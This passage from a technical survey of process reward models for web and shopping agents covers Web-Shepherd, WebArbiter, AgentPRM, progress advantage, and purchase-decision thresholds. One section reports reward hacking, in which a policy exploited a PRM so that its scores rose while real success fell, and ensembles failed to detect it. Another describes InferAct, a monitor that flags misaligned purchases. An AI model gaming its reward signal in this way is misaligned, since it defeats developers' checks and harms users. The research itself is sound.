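The Mind2Web figure was still rising steeply at the full dataset size, so more expert recordings would probably have helped. Reducing the maximum number of rejected actions per expert action from four to three lowered trajectory accuracy from 48.6% to 24.9% on Mind2Web and from 60% to 20% on WebArena. This is encouraging for developers on a budget, because language models can generate more rejected actions cheaply, while each new recording takes an annotator's time.

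The researchers also trained a version of the model with Bradley–Terry training, a common method that teaches a reward model only to score the preferred item in a pair above the other. This version did worse with the same data, particularly on WebArena. They concluded that it made poor use of the checklist.

### Live search

The live test applied best-of-n to single actions on WebArena-lite. At each step, the researchers sampled 20 outputs from the policy and used the PRM to choose among the five most frequent actions. The table compares this with the policy acting alone and with a prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, which was instructed to score actions against a checklist but not trained to do so.

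| Policy | No search | Prompted GPT-4o-mini judge | Web-Shepherd 3B | Web-Shepherd 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.64% | 24.24% | 32.12% | 34.55% |
| GPT-4o | 31.52% | 26.67% | 36.97% | 39.39% |

GPT-4o-mini completed 57 tasks when the 8B model chose its actions, compared with 39 without it. This was more than GPT-4o completed alone. The gain on the 46 shopping tasks was small. GPT-4o-mini completed 10 alone, 12 with the 8B model and 15 with the 3B model.

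Adding a step scorer can make an agent less reliable. The prompted GPT-4o-mini judge reduced GPT-4o's total from 52 tasks to 44, probably because it overruled the stronger policy's good choices. On WebRewardBench, GPT-4o-mini ranked the preferred action first at only 39.1% of WebArena steps, even with a reference checklist. Without a checklist, it judged even less accurately and lowered the GPT-4o-mini policy's success rate from 23.64% to 15.75%.

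In a separate experiment, the agent used the PRM's written feedback to revise its proposed action whenever the action scored lower than the previous step. With the 8B PRM, this raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate to 27.88%, a smaller gain than choosing among five candidates.

The Web-Shepherd paper also reports results on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow, which was absent from Web-Shepherd's training data. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 9.39% of tasks alone, 12.42% with the prompted judge, 14.85% with the 3B model and 15.76% with the 8B model. The benefit carried over to unfamiliar software, but most attempts still failed, and no version of the agent completed any task that involved filtering a list. A PRM can only choose among the candidates it receives, and the paper attributes the poor results on menu tasks to unreliable candidates from the policy.

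These experiments do not include an ORM, although WebArena-lite would have allowed one. The results therefore show that good step scores are better than none, but not that they are better than outcome scores.

The researchers also did not count wrong irreversible actions separately. Even the best combination, GPT-4o with the 8B model, failed 100 of the 165 tasks. Some of those attempts may have ended harmlessly on a search page and others with a wrong order or a deleted post, but the success rate counts them all as failures. It could even rise along with the number of wrong orders if the checklist makes the agent more likely to complete a purchase. With this kind of search, the agent always carries out the highest-scoring candidate, however low the score, so it cannot choose to do nothing.

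### Three common errors

Web-Shepherd identifies three frequent sources of error from individual cases, one of which is misjudging what an action would lead to. In one example, an agent had filled in a customer's new address and could either click a button on the page or scroll down to look for the save button. Both actions received four "Yes" labels and one "No", but the click scored 0.754 while the scroll, which was the right choice, scored 0.588. A similar mistake at a checkout would be expensive, since a click that might commit the customer to a purchase would score higher than a harmless scroll.

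Web-Shepherd also misinterpreted the current page, often because it failed to account for the effect of an earlier action, and the agent then repeated the action. This wastes a step if the action is a search, but it may place a duplicate order if the action is clicking "buy now".

The remaining error was in the checklists, which sometimes included things the website did not offer, such as a filter. For a purchase, a missing subgoal could be worse than an invented one, because if the checklist leaves out the 40-dollar limit, no part of the score directly penalises an expensive lamp. GPT-4o rated the 8B model's checklists 3.68 out of 5 for covering the key steps of a task. A separate model trained only to write checklists scored 3.97, so a developer may do better to use one model to write checklists and another to score actions.

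### Later reward models for web agents

Other systems soon used checklist scoring too, including the search system *WebOperator* (2025). But *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that checklists are brittle. A checklist written at the start may not fit a page with an unexpected layout or a task with several equally good routes, and it can give credit to actions that only look correct.

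The WebArbiter PRM compares two candidate actions at a time. It generates criteria suited to the instruction and the current page, compares the actions against them in writing, and picks the better one. To choose among five candidates, it runs a knockout tournament. Its training data uses the same expert and rejected actions as Web-Shepherd's. WebArbiter first learned to imitate answers that OpenAI's o3 wrote for 10,000 pairs. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on the remaining roughly 20,000 pairs, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

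Zhang and colleagues also released a larger benchmark, WebPRMBench, with 1,150 steps. Besides Mind2Web, WebArena and WorkArena, it covers AssistantBench, a set of tasks on live websites. Each step again has one correct action and four rejected ones. The table gives the percentage of steps at which the model preferred the correct action to all four rejected ones.

| Model | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Average |
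|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 39.2 | 42.8 | 53.3 | 35.9 | 42.8 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 73.7 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 62.4 | 71.6 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 65.5 |
| WebArbiter 7B | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 74.6 |

Web-Shepherd does much worse on WebPRMBench than on its own benchmark, WebRewardBench. It put the right action first at only 43.9% of WebArena steps in WebPRMBench, compared with 95.7% in WebRewardBench, and its WebPRMBench average is hardly better than that of a small general model with no reward training. WebPRMBench has 201 WebArena steps, compared with 69 in WebRewardBench, and its rejected actions come from a wider range of models. The gap is a reason to be wary of accuracy figures from a benchmark built by a PRM's own creators, including WebArbiter's 74.6% on WebPRMBench. The WebPRMBench average also gives AssistantBench's 30 steps as much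 weight as Mind2Web's 707.

The GPT-5 row weakens one of the Web-Shepherd paper's main arguments, that prompted general models score steps poorly. That was true of the models it tested in 2025. A year later, GPT-5 was well ahead of Web-Shepherd on average and slightly ahead of WebArbiter on the WebArena steps, without special training. The remaining case for small trained PRMs rests more on cost. The Web-Shepherd paper estimated $4.67 per 1,000 judgements for its 3B model and $435.74 for GPT-4o.

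It is also unclear how much the checklist contributes. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on the same data to name the better action, without a checklist or written reasoning, it averaged 55.8%, well above Web-Shepherd. But in earlier tests by Web-Shepherd's developers, removing either the checklist or the feedback made their model worse. The two teams used different base models and benchmarks, so neither result is conclusive.

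In live search on WebArena-lite, with five candidates per step, WebArbiter reached a success rate of 40.5% with GPT-4o-mini as the policy, compared with 34.3% for Web-Shepherd. With GPT-4o, the rates were 47.0% and 40.7%. (These are plain averages over five types of site, so Web-Shepherd's figures differ slightly from its totals above.) WebArbiter also did better on shopping tasks, the closest to the lamp example, reaching 37.8% with GPT-4o-mini compared with 26.1% for Web-Shepherd. On content-management tasks, which follow more standard patterns, Web-Shepherd's checklist did slightly better with GPT-4o-mini and equally well with GPT-4o.

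The comparison is not exact because Zhang and colleagues copied Web-Shepherd's results from the earlier paper and, judging by their percentages, seem to have run WebArbiter on only about 155 of the 165 tasks. Even if WebArbiter had failed all the missing tasks, it would still lead by 63 completed tasks to 57 with GPT-4o-mini, and by 72 to 65 with GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues also cite irreversible actions, such as submitting an incorrect form, as a reason to use PRMs, but they didn't include an ORM in their search test or count such errors either.

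*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) addresses misjudged consequences more directly. Its reward model is trained on the same collection of actions, but also takes as input a prediction of the page each candidate would lead to. Adding these predictions improved its accuracy on WebPRMBench, with the rest of the training unchanged. The model outperformed Web-Shepherd and performed comparably to WebArbiter.

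Some newer systems still use subgoals. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, to check subgoals and a trained ORM to check whether the agent has reached the final goal. For a purchase, this separation prevents credit for searching from hiding a wrong order in the final check.

WebArbiter and the 8B version of Web-Shepherd read only the text of a page. If only a photograph shows the lamp's finish, neither can tell whether it is brass or black. Adding screenshots may not be enough to fix this. They raised the trajectory accuracy of Web-Shepherd's 3B version from 60% to 65% on the WebArena set but lowered it on all three Mind2Web sets.

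## Scoring actions by their chance of leading to success

Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter learned from the actions of human experts. A PRM can also learn from the policy's own rollouts, which give an estimate of each action's value. If each rollout either passes or fails, an action's value is its chance of leading to success. This method doesn't need expert recordings or a checklist, but it needs a program that can check results and an environment where failed attempts do no harm.

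### Counting successful rollouts

The simplest version is Monte Carlo estimation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. Suppose the agent has just selected the brass finish. The developer saves this state and runs the policy from it eight times. If six runs end with the right lamp, the click gets a label of 0.75.

With only eight runs, if the true value is 0.5, the label will be 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher, about 29% of the time. The method in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore trains the PRM on the count, six successes out of eight, instead of treating 0.75 as the exact value.

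All eight runs have to start from the same state, which is possible in WebShop or ALFWorld but not in a live shop. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li et al., 2026) cites this as a main obstacle to building PRMs for agents. A shopping agent's labels therefore have to come from a simulated shop and are only as realistic as the simulation.

Two papers from 2025 use the policy's own attempts in this way, and both call the result AgentPRM. Choudhury published the first, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, in February, and Xi and colleagues published the second in November.

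### Choudhury's AgentPRM

Choudhury trains the PRM and the policy in turn, in rounds of three stages. In the first stage, the policy makes 10,000 attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld. A program groups the attempts by the state–action pairs they pass through and gives each pair the average reward of its attempts:

Q̂(s, a) = (1 / n) × Σ γ^d × r

Here n is the number of attempts that pass through the pair, r is an attempt's final reward, d is the number of steps remaining in that attempt, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

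This avoids saving and restoring states because the policy tries each task several times, and the attempts pass through some of the same states. But the attempts soon diverge. Choudhury notes that far fewer states come up repeatedly than come up once, and exact repeats would presumably be even rarer in a shop with a million products. Many labels must therefore be the result of a single attempt, though the PRM can still learn sensible values by averaging over similar situations.

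In the second stage, the PRM learns to predict these labels. In the third, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards actions that the PRM scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from the previous round's policy, because the PRM was trained only on that policy's behaviour. The new policy then makes the attempts for the next round.

Both models were versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The table shows their success rates on 134 tasks in unfamiliar rooms.

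| Policy | Acting alone | PRM chooses among 16 candidates per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, reached 76.1% with the same prompt and no special training. Most of the improvement came from training the policy. Choosing among 16 candidates raised the number of solved tasks by 14 after round 1, but by only 4 in each of the other rows.

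Choudhury also tested InversePRM, a variant for cases where no program can check the result. It learns to distinguish an expert's steps from the policy's own, without any information about success. The expert was another language model with a success rate of 91.0%. With 10,000 expert attempts, the policy's success rate reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, compared with 63.4% from imitating the same attempts. InversePRM still requires the policy to practise in the environment.

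### Over-optimising the PRM

When training continued for longer against a PRM built from 10,000 attempts, the success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the PRM's scores kept rising. The policy had learned to choose actions that the PRM scored too highly. Choudhury calls this reward hacking and says it happens because the policy moves away from the behaviour the PRM was trained on, and because the PRM was trained on too few attempts. Retraining the PRM on new attempts in each round reduced the problem.

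It was harder to detect when the policy was exploiting the PRM. Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge when the policy began to exploit one of them, but all the scores rose together. The decline was visible only in the measured success rate, so the developer of a shopping agent would have to keep checking completed orders in a simulated shop, even when the PRM's scores are high.

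Noisy labels also made training unstable. In one run with 10,000 attempts, success dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then replaced half of each label with the action's advantage under a separate reference policy, estimated from 70,000 attempts. With these labels, success rose steadily to 82%, although the reference policy reached only 65%.

### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues call an action's value its "promise" and the change in value from one action to the next "progress". In a shop that always responds to an action in the same way and gives no reward before the end, the value of the current state equals the value of the action that led to it, so progress is the same as advantage.

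They illustrate why promise is not enough with an agent that has to log in before posting a comment. Opening the login page is necessary, even though it takes the agent away from the page with the comment box. The example is not entirely convincing, because value measures the chance of eventual success rather than the distance to a page. An accurate value would already be high for opening the login page.

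The case for progress is clearer in the training objective, which adds two penalties:

Loss = ½ (M_t − Q̂_t)² + β × [(M_t − M_{t−1}) − (Q̂_t − Q̂_{t−1})]²

M_t is the PRM's score for action t, Q̂_t is the label, and β sets the weight of the progress term (1 in the experiments). Suppose the labels are 0.8 for opening a lamp's page and 0.1 for selecting black. One PRM scores these actions 0.9 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.0. Every score is wrong by 0.1, so the first penalty is the same for both PRMs. But the first PRM's scores fall by 0.7, as the labels do, so it has no progress penalty. The second PRM's scores fall by 0.9, which is 0.2 too much, so its progress penalty is 0.04. The progress term trains the PRM to get the changes between scores right, even when all its scores are somewhat too high or too low.

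The trained PRM still outputs a single number, its estimate of value. Ranking candidates on the same page by value or by advantage gives the same order, because the advantage subtracts the same state value from each candidate's value. When Xi and colleagues removed the progress term, their 3B model did worse in both best-of-n and beam search.

### Temporal-difference labels

Running 16 rollouts from every step of an attempt is expensive. Xi and colleagues instead sample 16 whole attempts per instruction and label each action with a mixture of the attempt's final reward and the PRM's own scores for later actions. Labels that use a model's later predictions to correct its earlier ones are called temporal-difference labels. Without discounting, the formula reduces to:

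Q̂_t = λ^(T−t) × r + (1 − λ) × (M_t + λM_{t+1} + … + λ^(T−t−1) × M_{T−1})

T is the last step, and λ, set to 0.95 here, controls how much the label relies on the real result. The last action's label is the final reward.

Suppose the PRM currently scores opening a lamp's page at 0.8 and selecting black at 0.6. The agent then buys the black lamp and fails, for a reward of 0. The new label for selecting black is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The label for opening the page is 0.05 × (0.8 + 0.95 × 0.6), or about 0.07, although opening it was a reasonable choice. In another attempt, the agent opens the same page, selects brass and succeeds, so the label for opening the page is close to 1. Over many attempts, the PRM learns a value between these two labels.

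WebShop attempts in these experiments have at most six actions, so the final reward makes up at least 0.95⁵, or 77%, of every label. On such short tasks, the method mostly copies the final reward to the earlier steps and relies on averaging over many attempts. In a 20-step task, the final reward would make up only about 38% of the first action's label, and the PRM's own predictions would matter much more.

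On WebShop, the Monte Carlo method sampled 1.9 times as many tokens as the temporal-difference method and did slightly worse. Its success rate was 72.0%, against 74.0% for temporal-difference, with the best of 64 finished attempts, and 70.5%, against 76.0%, with the widest beam search. The test has only 100 instructions, so the best-of-64 difference is two tasks. The Monte Carlo labels also followed a cruder rule than Choudhury's averages, so it is hard to tell whether the sampling method or the labelling rule caused the difference.

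### How a label can hide a bad purchase

A cruder rule than averaging rollout outcomes gives an action a label of 1 if any of its rollouts succeeds and 0 if none does. Suppose that one of eight rollouts from a state buys the right lamp and the other seven buy the wrong one. The cruder rule gives a label of 1, while the average gives 0.125. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls the any-success rule "hard estimation" and the average "soft estimation".

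The hard rule comes from mathematics, where it makes more sense because a step in a proof is right or wrong regardless of who continues it. A failed rollout may show only that the model finishing the proof is weak. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules using eight rollouts per step. They performed about equally well on the raw data, but the hard rule did substantially better once examples were removed where the rollouts and a language-model judge disagreed about the location of the error.

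*SCAN* (2025) attributes the noise in rollout-based labels to the limits of the model that completes the rollouts, since a PRM trained on these labels learns only that model's chance of success. For a shopping agent, that chance is the useful quantity, provided the same policy will do the shopping. If seven of eight rollouts end with the wrong lamp, the single real run probably will too.

More rollouts make the average more accurate, but they also make the hard rule more likely to label an action as good. The table shows how often it does so.

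| True chance of success | Labelled good with 8 rollouts | Labelled good with 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 12.5% | 66% | 88% |
| 50% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |

Related problems occur in mathematics. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that positive labels are least reliable when only a few rollouts succeeded. *GenPRM* (2025) reports that many steps with at least one successful rollout are wrong, and it divides the success rate after each step by the rate before it. If selecting black lowers the rate from 0.8 to 0.125, the ratio is about 0.16, which makes the mistake easy to see.

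Hard labels can prevent a PRM from ranking actions. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) proves that if the scores for all candidates on a task are off by the same amount in the same direction, the choice between them does not change. Hard labels do not meet this condition, because an action that leads to success in one of eight rollouts gets the same label as an action that leads to success in all eight.

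In WebShop, both rules give the same score to the "Buy" click, since the attempt ends there and no rollouts remain. They differ on earlier actions, which may include payments. If an agent pays for a non-refundable flight and one rollout in eight then finds a hotel room, the hard rule labels the payment as good.

Average success rates can also hide the risk of a harmful failure. Suppose half the rollouts from one page succeed and half run out of time while searching, while from another page half succeed and half buy a non-refundable wrong item. Both pages get 0.5. If a wrong purchase gets a reward of −1 instead of 0, their values become 0.5 and 0, and the PRM can learn to score them differently.

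WebShop's partial rewards can instead favor pages that lead to wrong purchases. Buying the black lamp earns 0.67, so a page from which every rollout buys it gets a higher average than a page from which 60% buy the right lamp and the rest buy nothing. For purchases, a developer would do better to average pass-or-fail results and add a penalty for wrong orders.

### An ORM and AgentPRM in beam search

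Xi and colleagues compared their PRM with an ORM and a process value model (PVM) on 100 WebShop instructions. The PVM learns from steps but gives every step the final reward of its attempt. In a 4×4 beam search, the agent keeps four paths, tries four actions on each, and returns the finished path with the highest score.

| Model size | Scorer | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | ORM | 19.5% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
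| 0.5B | PVM | 30.0% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.5B | AgentPRM | 30.5% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| 3B | ORM | 51.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| 3B | PVM | 50.5% | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| 3B | AgentPRM | 61.0% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

Without search, policies trained on expert attempts succeeded on 30.5% of instructions with the 0.5B model and 46.0% with the 3B model. The small ORM therefore lowered the agent's success rate, and searching more widely lowered it further.

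The likely reason is that an ORM learns only from finished attempts, while beam search uses it to score unfinished ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of this for models that score text. If training compares only complete texts, it places no constraint on the scores of incomplete ones. A model could give every incomplete text a score of 0 and still score complete texts perfectly. Beam search using such a model would keep and discard paths arbitrarily, and a search that discards more paths at each step has more chances to lose a good one.

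The theorem shows only that the scores can be arbitrary. The 3B ORM raised success from 46.0% to as much as 59.0%, so its scores for unfinished paths must have contained some useful information.

Rashid and colleagues recommend training on incomplete texts and giving each one the label of the complete text it came from. The PVM applies the same idea to agents. Under the definition in Lambert's textbook, which is based on training labels, the PVM is an ORM trained on unfinished attempts. With the 0.5B model and a 4×4 search, this training accounts for almost all the improvement, from 18.5% to 50.0%, and AgentPRM adds only 1.5 points. With the 3B model, the PVM is no better than the ordinary ORM, and AgentPRM adds 13.5 points. It is unclear why the pattern changes, especially since AgentPRM's labels on these short tasks are close to the copied rewards used to train the PVM.

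AgentPRM also worked well on finished attempts. When it chose the best of 64 complete attempts, the 3B model succeeded on 74.0% of instructions, nearly as many as with the 8×8 beam search. When a shop can be copied freely, the quality of the scorer seems to matter more than whether it chooses between steps or whole attempts.

Neither result comes from a test that limits the agent to one real purchase. The beam search works on copies of the simulated shop, and several paths can end in "Buy" before the agent returns one of them. A more realistic version would treat each path as a draft order, score its final click, and place only the order with the best score.

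Choudhury considers beam search impractical for agents because they cannot list in advance how an unpredictable environment might respond. Xi and colleagues assume that the same action always leads to the same result, which is true enough of a simulated catalogue but less so of a shop whose stock and prices change during the search.

### Step scores without training a PRM

Many developers first train a language model on text and then improve it with reinforcement learning. Oh and colleagues found that a comparison of the model before and after this last stage already provides step scores. They call the score "progress advantage":

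A(s, a) = β × log [ π_trained(a | s) / π_reference(a | s) ]

The two π terms are the probabilities that the trained model and the earlier reference model give to the same action, and β is the strength of the penalty that kept the trained model close to the reference. Suppose the trained model selects brass with probability 0.6 and the reference model selects it with probability 0.3. With β set to 1, the score for brass is log 2, or about 0.69. If the models select black with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, respectively, the score for black is about −1.39.

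The formula works because the penalty applies to every change in behaviour. An ideally trained model makes an action more likely only to the extent that the extra reward justifies the penalty, so the size of the change measures the size of the benefit. Oh and colleagues proved that this holds even when the environment responds unpredictably. The result differs slightly from an ordinary advantage, which averages zero over the policy's own actions, because including the penalty raises the average above zero.

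The proof assumes that training reached the best possible policy, which nobody outside the company that trained the model can easily check. The score also depends on what that company rewarded, which may have had little to do with buying the right lamp. Computing the score requires access to both versions of the model, so the method can't be used with most commercial models.

Oh and colleagues tested the method by choosing the best of eight finished attempts. The table shows success rates on 100 WebShop tasks.

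| Method | Gemma 4 4B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, always taking the likeliest word | 32.0% | 21.0% |
| Average of the eight sampled attempts | 41.6% | 26.4% |
| Chosen by ThinkPRM 14B, a PRM trained on mathematics | 43.0% | 33.0% |
| Chosen by progress advantage | 45.0% | 42.0% |
| At least one of the eight succeeds | 53.0% | 49.0% |

The method did well with Qwen, finding a successful attempt in 42 of the 49 tasks that had one. But on a benchmark of software commands it only matched the single attempt in the first row, and on AgentDojo, which covers office, banking and travel tasks, it did worse than that attempt.

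These figures are also somewhat optimistic because, for each model and benchmark, the researchers reported the best of 25 ways to combine the scores of words and steps into a score for the whole attempt. With one fixed method for all the best-of-eight tests, progress advantage still had the best average rank, but by a smaller margin.

In a separate WebShop test with a Qwen2.5 7B policy, Oh and colleagues trained their own version of Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM. It chose a successful attempt in 33 of 100 tasks, compared with 35 for progress advantage and an average of 31 for the eight attempts. The gap between the two methods is only two tasks, though Oh and colleagues describe AgentPRM as far behind. It is more surprising that AgentPRM helped so little, given its large gains in the original paper. The policy and training details differed, so this is not an exact replication, but it suggests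 that the original gains may not transfer easily to another setup.

Oh and colleagues also used the scores to predict whether customer-service agents would succeed. They measured the chance that a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. On airline tasks, progress advantage achieved 0.72 to 0.87 across four models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted as a judge, achieved 0.52 to 0.73. The uncertainty is large because there were only 50 tasks. On 114 retail tasks, which include returns and changes to orders, Claude was clearly better for three of the four models, at 0.85 to 0.90 compared with 0.68 to 0.72.

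On the retail tasks, the scores of successful and failed attempts stayed close together until the end, and the last step was the most informative. Oh and colleagues point out that a single command can settle a retail task's outcome. A developer could score that command before the agent sends it, since the formula needs only the history and the proposed text. In their tests, however, Oh and colleagues scored attempts that had already finished.

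## Deciding whether to make the purchase

An agent that has scored its final click still needs a rule for acting on the score. If it has a lamp in the basket, it can buy it, keep looking or ask the user. The best choice depends on how likely the lamp is to be right and how bad it would be to buy the wrong one.

### A threshold for buying

Let q be the probability that the purchase is right, B the benefit of a right purchase after subtracting the price, and L the loss from a wrong one. On average, buying is worth qB − (1 − q)L. Let C be the value of continuing, meaning what the customer gains on average if the agent leaves this basket and carries on looking. The agent should buy when

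qB − (1 − q)L > C, or equivalently q > (L + C) / (B + L)

Suppose the right lamp is worth 58 dollars to the customer and costs 38 dollars, so B is 20 dollars. If the seller refuses returns, a wrong lamp costs the customer the 38 dollars plus perhaps 12 dollars' worth of trouble, so L is 50 dollars. If the seller accepts returns, L might be 5 dollars for return postage. The table gives the lowest q at which the agent should buy.

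| Seller's policy | Nothing to gain from continuing | Continuing is worth 8 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| No returns (L = 50) | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Returns accepted (L = 5) | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The basket judge in the earlier example was right about 87.1% of the baskets it accepted, which is enough to justify buying in all four cases. But on the hard instructions, only 65.9% of accepted baskets were right, so buying a non-refundable lamp would lose about 3.90 dollars on average.

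Choosing the best of five candidates sets no such threshold, and adding "keep looking" as a candidate fixes this only if the scores account for losses. Training a PRM on pass-or-fail results from WebShop in effect sets L to zero, because a wrong purchase and an unfinished search both earn nothing. With L at zero, an agent that is running out of steps should buy whatever is in the basket.

The rule also works only if q is an actual probability, which a developer has to check with calibration tests. Web-Shepherd's average over subgoals is not a probability.

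### The value of waiting

The value of continuing depends on what the agent can still find. Suppose it can prepare more baskets for the same judge, at a cost of 1.84 dollars each in time and computing. A new basket has a 0.54 chance of being right and accepted, a 0.08 chance of being wrong and accepted, and a 0.38 chance of rejection, which puts the agent back where it started. With a non-refundable lamp, this gives

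C = −1.84 + 0.54 × 20 − 0.08 × 50 + 0.38 × C

and so C is 8 dollars. If the seller accepts returns, the same calculation gives 13.80 dollars, and the threshold becomes 0.75 instead of the 0.52 in the table. Easy returns make buying now less risky, but they do the same for any later purchase.

Continuing can also be valuable because the agent learns something. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses this for the development of natural land that nobody can restore afterwards. Developing now gives up the chance to use information that arrives later, so even someone who doesn't mind risk should require more than a positive expected benefit before developing. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open an option value.

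Suppose the lamp has a 0.8 chance of being right, and the only doubt is whether it is dimmable. The seller will answer by tomorrow, and the delay costs the customer 2 dollars. Buying a non-refundable lamp now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6 dollars. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 20 − 2 = 14 dollars, because the agent then buys only if the lamp is dimmable. If the seller accepts returns, buying now is worth 15 dollars, so the agent should not wait.

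### When to ask the user

The agent can also ask the user. Let k be the value lost by interrupting them, and assume for now that they always recognise a wrong lamp. Asking is then worth qB + (1 − q)C − k. It is better than buying when (1 − q)(L + C) is greater than k, and better than continuing when q(B − C) is greater than k.

If an interruption costs 2 dollars and continuing is worth nothing, the agent should ask about a non-refundable lamp whenever q is between 0.10 and 0.96. For a returnable lamp, the range is 0.10 to 0.60, and above that the agent should buy without asking.

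These ranges shrink quickly if users are careless. If a user misses half of all wrong purchases, the range for the non-refundable lamp narrows to between 0.60 and 0.92, and asking is never the best option for the returnable lamp.

### InferAct

An agent could limit its questions to suspicious purchases. *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) introduced InferAct, an early method for finding them. The developer first lists the critical actions, and in WebShop the only one is the "Buy Now" click. When the agent attempts a critical action, a language model reads the actions and pages so far and writes down the task the agent seems to be doing. The model then compares this task with the customer's request. If they don't match, InferAct alerts the customer before the click goes through.

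The item bought can be more specific than the request, but not less specific. For example, a grey vanity bench with metal legs satisfies a request for a vanity bench. For actions that can come in the middle of a task, such as heating food in ALFWorld, there is a further check of whether the agent is on the right track.

In one WebShop example, the customer wanted blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches, but the agent selected a custom size. Of the methods compared, only InferAct detected the mismatch. The black lamp is similar, since the task inferred from the path would be "buy a dimmable black desk lamp".

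Fang and colleagues compared InferAct with several prompted judges. With the direct prompt, the judge labels the whole path correct or incorrect. The step-by-step judge estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates. The main measure is Macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of flagged purchases that are wrong with the share of wrong purchases that the judge flags. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for correct purchases. A perfect judge gets 1. The table shows the WebShop results for three language models used as judges.

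| Method | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.289 |
| Step-by-step judge | 0.531 | 0.489 | 0.487 |
| InferAct | 0.570 | 0.544 | 0.619 |

Working out the apparent task before comparing it with the request seems to help. The results don't show that judging whole paths is better than judging steps, since the direct prompt also judges the whole path and did worst. The step-by-step judge was a general model following a prompt, not a trained PRM. Multiplying its estimates penalises long paths, since ten steps at 0.95 give only 0.60. The judge can also approve every click on a path where the agent never selected the brass finish, because the mistake is a missing step.

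All of these scores are modest. The paper's error counts and other measures fit a test of 272 attempted purchases, of which only 90 were right. Flagging every one of them would score about 0.40. (The direct prompt's 0.400 with GPT-4 Turbo may be a misprint, as its other reported figures imply about 0.53.)

With GPT-4 Turbo, InferAct seems to have flagged 142 of the 182 wrong purchases and 58 of the 90 right ones. Of the 72 purchases it let through, 32 were right, or 44%. That is high enough only if the lamp can be returned for a refund. The step-by-step judge missed fewer wrong purchases, about 24 compared with 40, but flagged more right ones, about 68 compared with 58. It made 92 errors in total, compared with InferAct's 98.

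The next table applies the lamp's costs to these counts, assuming there is nothing to gain from continuing. The agent either abandons the flagged purchases or asks a user about them. The user always judges correctly, and each question costs 2 dollars. The figures are total gains or losses in dollars, and those for the step-by-step judge are approximate.

| Method | Abandon flagged, no returns | Abandon flagged, returns accepted | Ask about flagged, no returns | Ask about flagged, returns accepted |
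|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | −7,300 | 890 | −7,300 | 890 |
| InferAct | −1,360 | 440 | −600 | 1,200 |
| Step-by-step judge | −760 | 320 | 150 | 1,230 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 0 | 1,260 | 1,260 |

When a wrong purchase is expensive, the step-by-step judge does better than InferAct despite having a lower Macro-F1. When returns are easy and there is no user to ask, the agent does best by ignoring both judges and going through with every purchase. If a user is available, asking about every purchase works best with this weak shopping agent.

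A developer could improve on these results by choosing the probability at which InferAct raises an alert according to how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that counting the two equally is a simplification. The developer would first need to correct InferAct's probabilities, because with GPT-4 Turbo on WebShop they differed from the observed frequencies by 39 percentage points on average.

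Fang and colleagues also tested letting the agent retry flagged purchases after feedback, for up to three rounds. GPT-4 Turbo played the user, with access to the correct product, and could review at most half of the tasks. False alarms counted toward this limit first. The agent's success rate rose from 30.0% to 47.7% with InferAct and to 37.7% with the step-by-step judge. Reviewing every task raised it to 57.0%. InferAct reached only 35.7% when the feedback said just whether a purchase was right or wrong, so most of its gain came from the explanations in the fuller feedback.

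These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. The newer WebShop results for BlackSwan are success rates for whole tasks, so they don't show how many wrong purchases a current judge would let through.

### What a wrong purchase costs in late 2026

In practice, L depends first on the seller. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay for purchases. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that businesses keep control of delivery and returns, and users keep their card's protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item. If the seller refuses to take back a black lamp in perfect condition, the customer needs grounds other than a defect for a refund.

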